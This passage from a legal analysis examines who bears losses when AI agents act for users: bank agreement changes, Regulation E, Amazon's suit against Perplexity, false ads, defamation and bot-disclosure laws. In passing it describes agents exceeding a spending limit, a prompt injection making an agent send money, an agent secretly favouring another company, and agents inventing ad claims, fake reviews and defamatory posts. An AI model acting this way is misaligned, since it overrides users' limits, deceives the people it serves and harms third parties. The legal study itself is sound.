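The law is least clear when a prompt injection tricks the agent itself into sending the money. The thief never had the login, and the agent's developer obtained it honestly. The bank and the user could each make an argument, but neither fits these facts exactly. The bank could argue that the user gave the agent access, so the exclusion applies and the user pays. The user could argue that the thief took control through fraud, and that Regulation E protects people whose access details a criminal obtains by fraud.

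In Europe, how much a user loses may depend more on how careful they were than it does in the United States. Customers generally bear at most €50 of an unauthorised payment in the EU and £35 in the UK, but they can lose this protection if they were grossly negligent. A European bank could try to argue that giving an agent a password was grossly negligent, an argument that US Regulation E doesn't allow.

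### Claims against the agent's developer

If the agent ignored a clear limit, it seems fair that its developer should pay. A user could try to sue for negligence, a defective product or breach of contract, but participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium in autumn 2025 doubted that many would. Legal fees could easily exceed the $180 the agent overspent on the tent. Many online services also require arbitration, which stops customers from bringing a class action. Their terms of service rarely give customers much to rely on, and customers have little power to negotiate better terms.

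Regulators could act against a pattern of harm more easily than one user could sue over a single purchase. Federal law bans unfair and deceptive practices, and the symposium's participants thought the ban could apply to an agent that secretly favoured another company while claiming to work for its user. Failing to disclose that an agent buys only from certain shops might also break the law. But an honest developer whose agent makes an occasional mistake may not have deceived anyone.

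The association expects little new federal law soon, and suggests private rules that would bind developers, shops and banks, much as card network rules already bind shops and banks. Such rules could settle disputes over agents without a court deciding each time what "authority" means. They would work best if they made the developer pay for breaches of a limit its software had accepted, since the developer is best placed to prevent them.

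### The terms that banks adopted in autumn 2026

In October, Citi barred outside agents from logging in or making transactions but still let some services read account data (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America said its limits would remain while it worked out who should be liable for payments that an AI authorises. It wanted a person to approve money leaving an account.

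In November, banks turned to liability. Citi (2026) added a section on outside AI agents to its online user agreement. It defines an agent broadly enough to include software that acts only when told to. Citi advises customers not to use such agents with their accounts at all. If they do, it applies these terms:

- Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by the customer, including errors and actions beyond the customer's instructions.
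- If the login leaks from the agent, Citi treats whatever anyone else does with it as authorised too.
- Citi has no duty to investigate whether an action was authorised, even if it conflicts with what the customer told the agent.
- The customer has to monitor the agent, and Citi can cut off its access without notice.

These terms don't apply to AI tools that Citi itself provides.

Other banks took similar positions within days, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report that draws on several US outlets. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, described the banks as telling customers they were on their own if an agent made a mistake or got hacked.

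| Bank | What it did | Position on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | Added a section to its online agreement in November | The customer authorised whatever the agent does, and whatever others do with a leaked login |
| PNC | Changed its terms on 18 November | The bank isn't responsible for an outside agent that the customer let in |
| Citizens | Emailed customers in the same week | The customer is responsible for everything an AI assistant does |
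| Wells Fargo | Put a new agreement into effect on 24 November | The bank may treat requests through an AI tool as the customer's own |
| JPMorgan and Bank of America | Restricted agents in October, and have since warned customers | Customers could be liable for an agent's mistakes |

The last row is based on Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (2026). The banks' wording varies more than the headlines suggest. The summary of changes in Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says only that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's, although 송 reports that the full terms include transactions the customer didn't want or intend. Wells Fargo also holds customers responsible for actions taken through the bank's own AI tools by people they have let into their accounts.

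### Can these terms override federal law?

The main argument against the banks is that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act bans any agreement that waives a customer's rights under the Act. The CFPB considers a contract that tries to waive them a violation in itself. So if a transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E, a bank can't change that by calling it authorised in its terms.

This argument is strong against Citi's term on leaked logins, which treats a thief's transfer as the customer's own, because the CFPB treats a transfer made with details stolen from a third party as unauthorised. The term on investigations also looks weak. Regulation E requires a bank to investigate promptly when a customer reports an error, and to review the relevant information in its own records. The bank also has to prove that the customer authorised the transfer. A bank that rejected every complaint involving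 an agent without investigating would struggle to meet either requirement.

The argument is weaker against the terms that cover an agent's own mistakes. Regulation E already makes customers bear the loss when someone they trusted with a login does more than they allowed, so those terms may add little. The CFPB also accepts that a customer can give a third party actual authority. The banks can therefore argue that their terms describe what the customer has authorised and don't waive any right.

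A Citi spokesperson replied publicly along these lines, saying the bank wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their login details and had changed its terms to make clear that they are responsible for activity through agents they let in. The agreement makes an exception for "applicable law" in the sentence about an agent's errors and actions beyond its authority, but not in the one about leaked logins. Even if a court would refuse to enforce the terms, they could discourage customers from reporting a loss.

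The banks also have a commercial reason to discourage agents. An agent could move idle cash into accounts that pay more interest. Albu cites an estimate by the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. The security concerns may still be valid, but this is a reason to be wary of a bank's claim that it blocks agents purely to protect customers.

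Regulators have reacted differently to the banks' limits on agent access and to their liability terms. Albu reported that in October regulators privately welcomed the limits, and that some officials thought the law might need clarifying. By December, regulators were asking whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers liable, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

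Until a court or regulator decides who bears the loss, a credit card is the safer way to let an agent pay. The worst outcome with a card is a disputed bill, whereas an agent with a bank login can empty the account, leaving the customer to argue with the bank to get the money back.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

A user's permission may also not be enough when a shop doesn't want agents. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its browser, Comet, which could log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things with the customer's permission but without Amazon's.

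In March 2026, a federal court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction ordering Perplexity to stop using agents to enter the protected parts of Amazon's systems and to delete any customer data it had collected there. According to *Delegating to Machines*, a set of legal slides, the court found that Amazon would probably win under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. A user's consent wasn't enough on its own, because a website's owner can still forbid agents.

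A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in 2016, when it ruled against Power Ventures, a company that had used Facebook members' logins with their permission and carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared this to borrowing a friend's jewellery from a safe deposit box, where the borrower needs the bank's permission to enter as well as the friend's permission to take the jewellery.

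Perplexity's best technical defence is that Comet runs on the user's own computer and that no Perplexity server ever contacts Amazon. If that is true, the user is arguably visiting Amazon with an unusual browser, and Power Ventures would be a poor comparison. This defence would be less useful to OpenAI or Meta, whose agents run in the cloud.

Perplexity also argues that customers should be free to choose how they shop, and that Amazon's real concern is that agents don't look at its ads. That may well be part of Amazon's motive, but a shop can be entitled to enforce a rule even if its reason is selfish. Perplexity adds that Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature uses an agent to buy from other companies' websites. This makes Amazon look inconsistent, though the legal argument would be stronger if those companies had told Amazon to stay out. If Amazon's view prevails, other shops could use it against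 Amazon.

The preliminary injunction against Perplexity didn't decide the case. It depended on who was likely to win, and an appeals court temporarily paused it later in March. The order applied to Perplexity, not its users, so it didn't make shoppers liable for using Comet. The reasoning could matter outside retail, because a bank that forbids agents might use it against a developer whose agent logs in with a customer's password.

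### False claims in ads

When an agent writes a false ad, the business that runs the ad is usually responsible for it. Under US federal law, an ad can be deceptive even if nobody intended to deceive, and an advertiser needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. The bicycle shop whose agent called a water-resistant jacket "waterproof" couldn't defend itself by saying the owner hadn't read the ad. Customers could demand refunds, and a competitor that lost sales could sue.

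Courts have had little sympathy for businesses that blame their software. In a 2024 case before a British Columbia tribunal, Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the reasoning would apply just as well to an agent that answers customers on Instagram.

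Responsibility is harder to assign if the advertising platform's own AI adds the false claim after the owner has approved the ad. Meta's terms make the advertiser responsible, but they bind only Meta and the advertiser and don't stop a regulator or a customer from pursuing Meta. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what other people publish on them. A platform whose AI wrote the claim may not be protected, because the words weren't entirely someone else's.

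Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake reviews, including those written by AI. Businesses can face fines if they knew, or should have known, that they were breaking the rule. An owner who asked an agent for fifty reviews from invented customers would have no excuse. If the owner asked only for "more good reviews", they might claim not to have known what the agent would do, but that claim is less convincing if they could have read the agent's audit trail.

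### Defamation by an unattended account

An agent can also harm someone who never agreed to deal with it, as happened to Scott Shambaugh. To win a defamation case in the United States, that person generally has to show that the agent's post made a false statement of fact about them, that other people saw it, that it harmed their reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. An accusation of hypocrisy is often a legally protected opinion, but an invented criminal record is a claim of fact.

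Fault is hard to establish when nobody read the post before it appeared. A private person usually has to prove negligence. They could argue that the operator was careless to let an agent write about named people without an approval step, particularly if the agent had made things up before. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it, and an operator who never saw the post can hardly have known that it was false. The rule for public figures therefore gives operators a perverse reason not to check posts, at least until someone complains. After a complaint, leaving the post online is much harder to defend.

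English defamation law gives less protection to an operator who didn't check what its agent posted. The person suing must show serious harm to their reputation, but generally doesn't have to prove that the publisher was careless or knew that the statement was false.

A claim against the developer of the underlying model is less likely to succeed. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he faced accusations of embezzlement. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist hadn't believed the claim, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes. Someone defamed in an agent's public post would have a stronger case than Walters, because the post's readers may have seen no such warning and may not know that an AI wrote it. But that person would probably have a stronger claim against whoever set up the agent and gave it the account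 than against the company that trained the model.

### Duties to disclose automation

Some laws require a business to disclose that people are communicating with software. California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote in an election. A clear and conspicuous label protects the person using the bot from liability under that law.

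The law covers only accounts where none, or almost none, of the posts or actions are the result of a person. If the owner of the bicycle shop reads and approves each reply, the account may fall outside the law, even if an agent writes every word. Breaking the law also requires an intention to deceive, so an unlabelled agent that truthfully answers questions about opening hours probably doesn't break it, but the fifty fake customers probably do.

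Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Two of its requirements are especially relevant to agents that post. Developers must design AI systems that interact directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless that is obvious. Businesses that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Article 50 also requires developers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply with that requirement.

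A business must disclose AI's role in text it publishes on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Local news that an agent posts would therefore need a label if no editor had checked it. A shop's announcement about new bicycles probably isn't a matter of public interest, so this duty wouldn't apply to it. But if the shop's agent also chats with customers, the agent's developer would have to make sure that they know they are talking to software.
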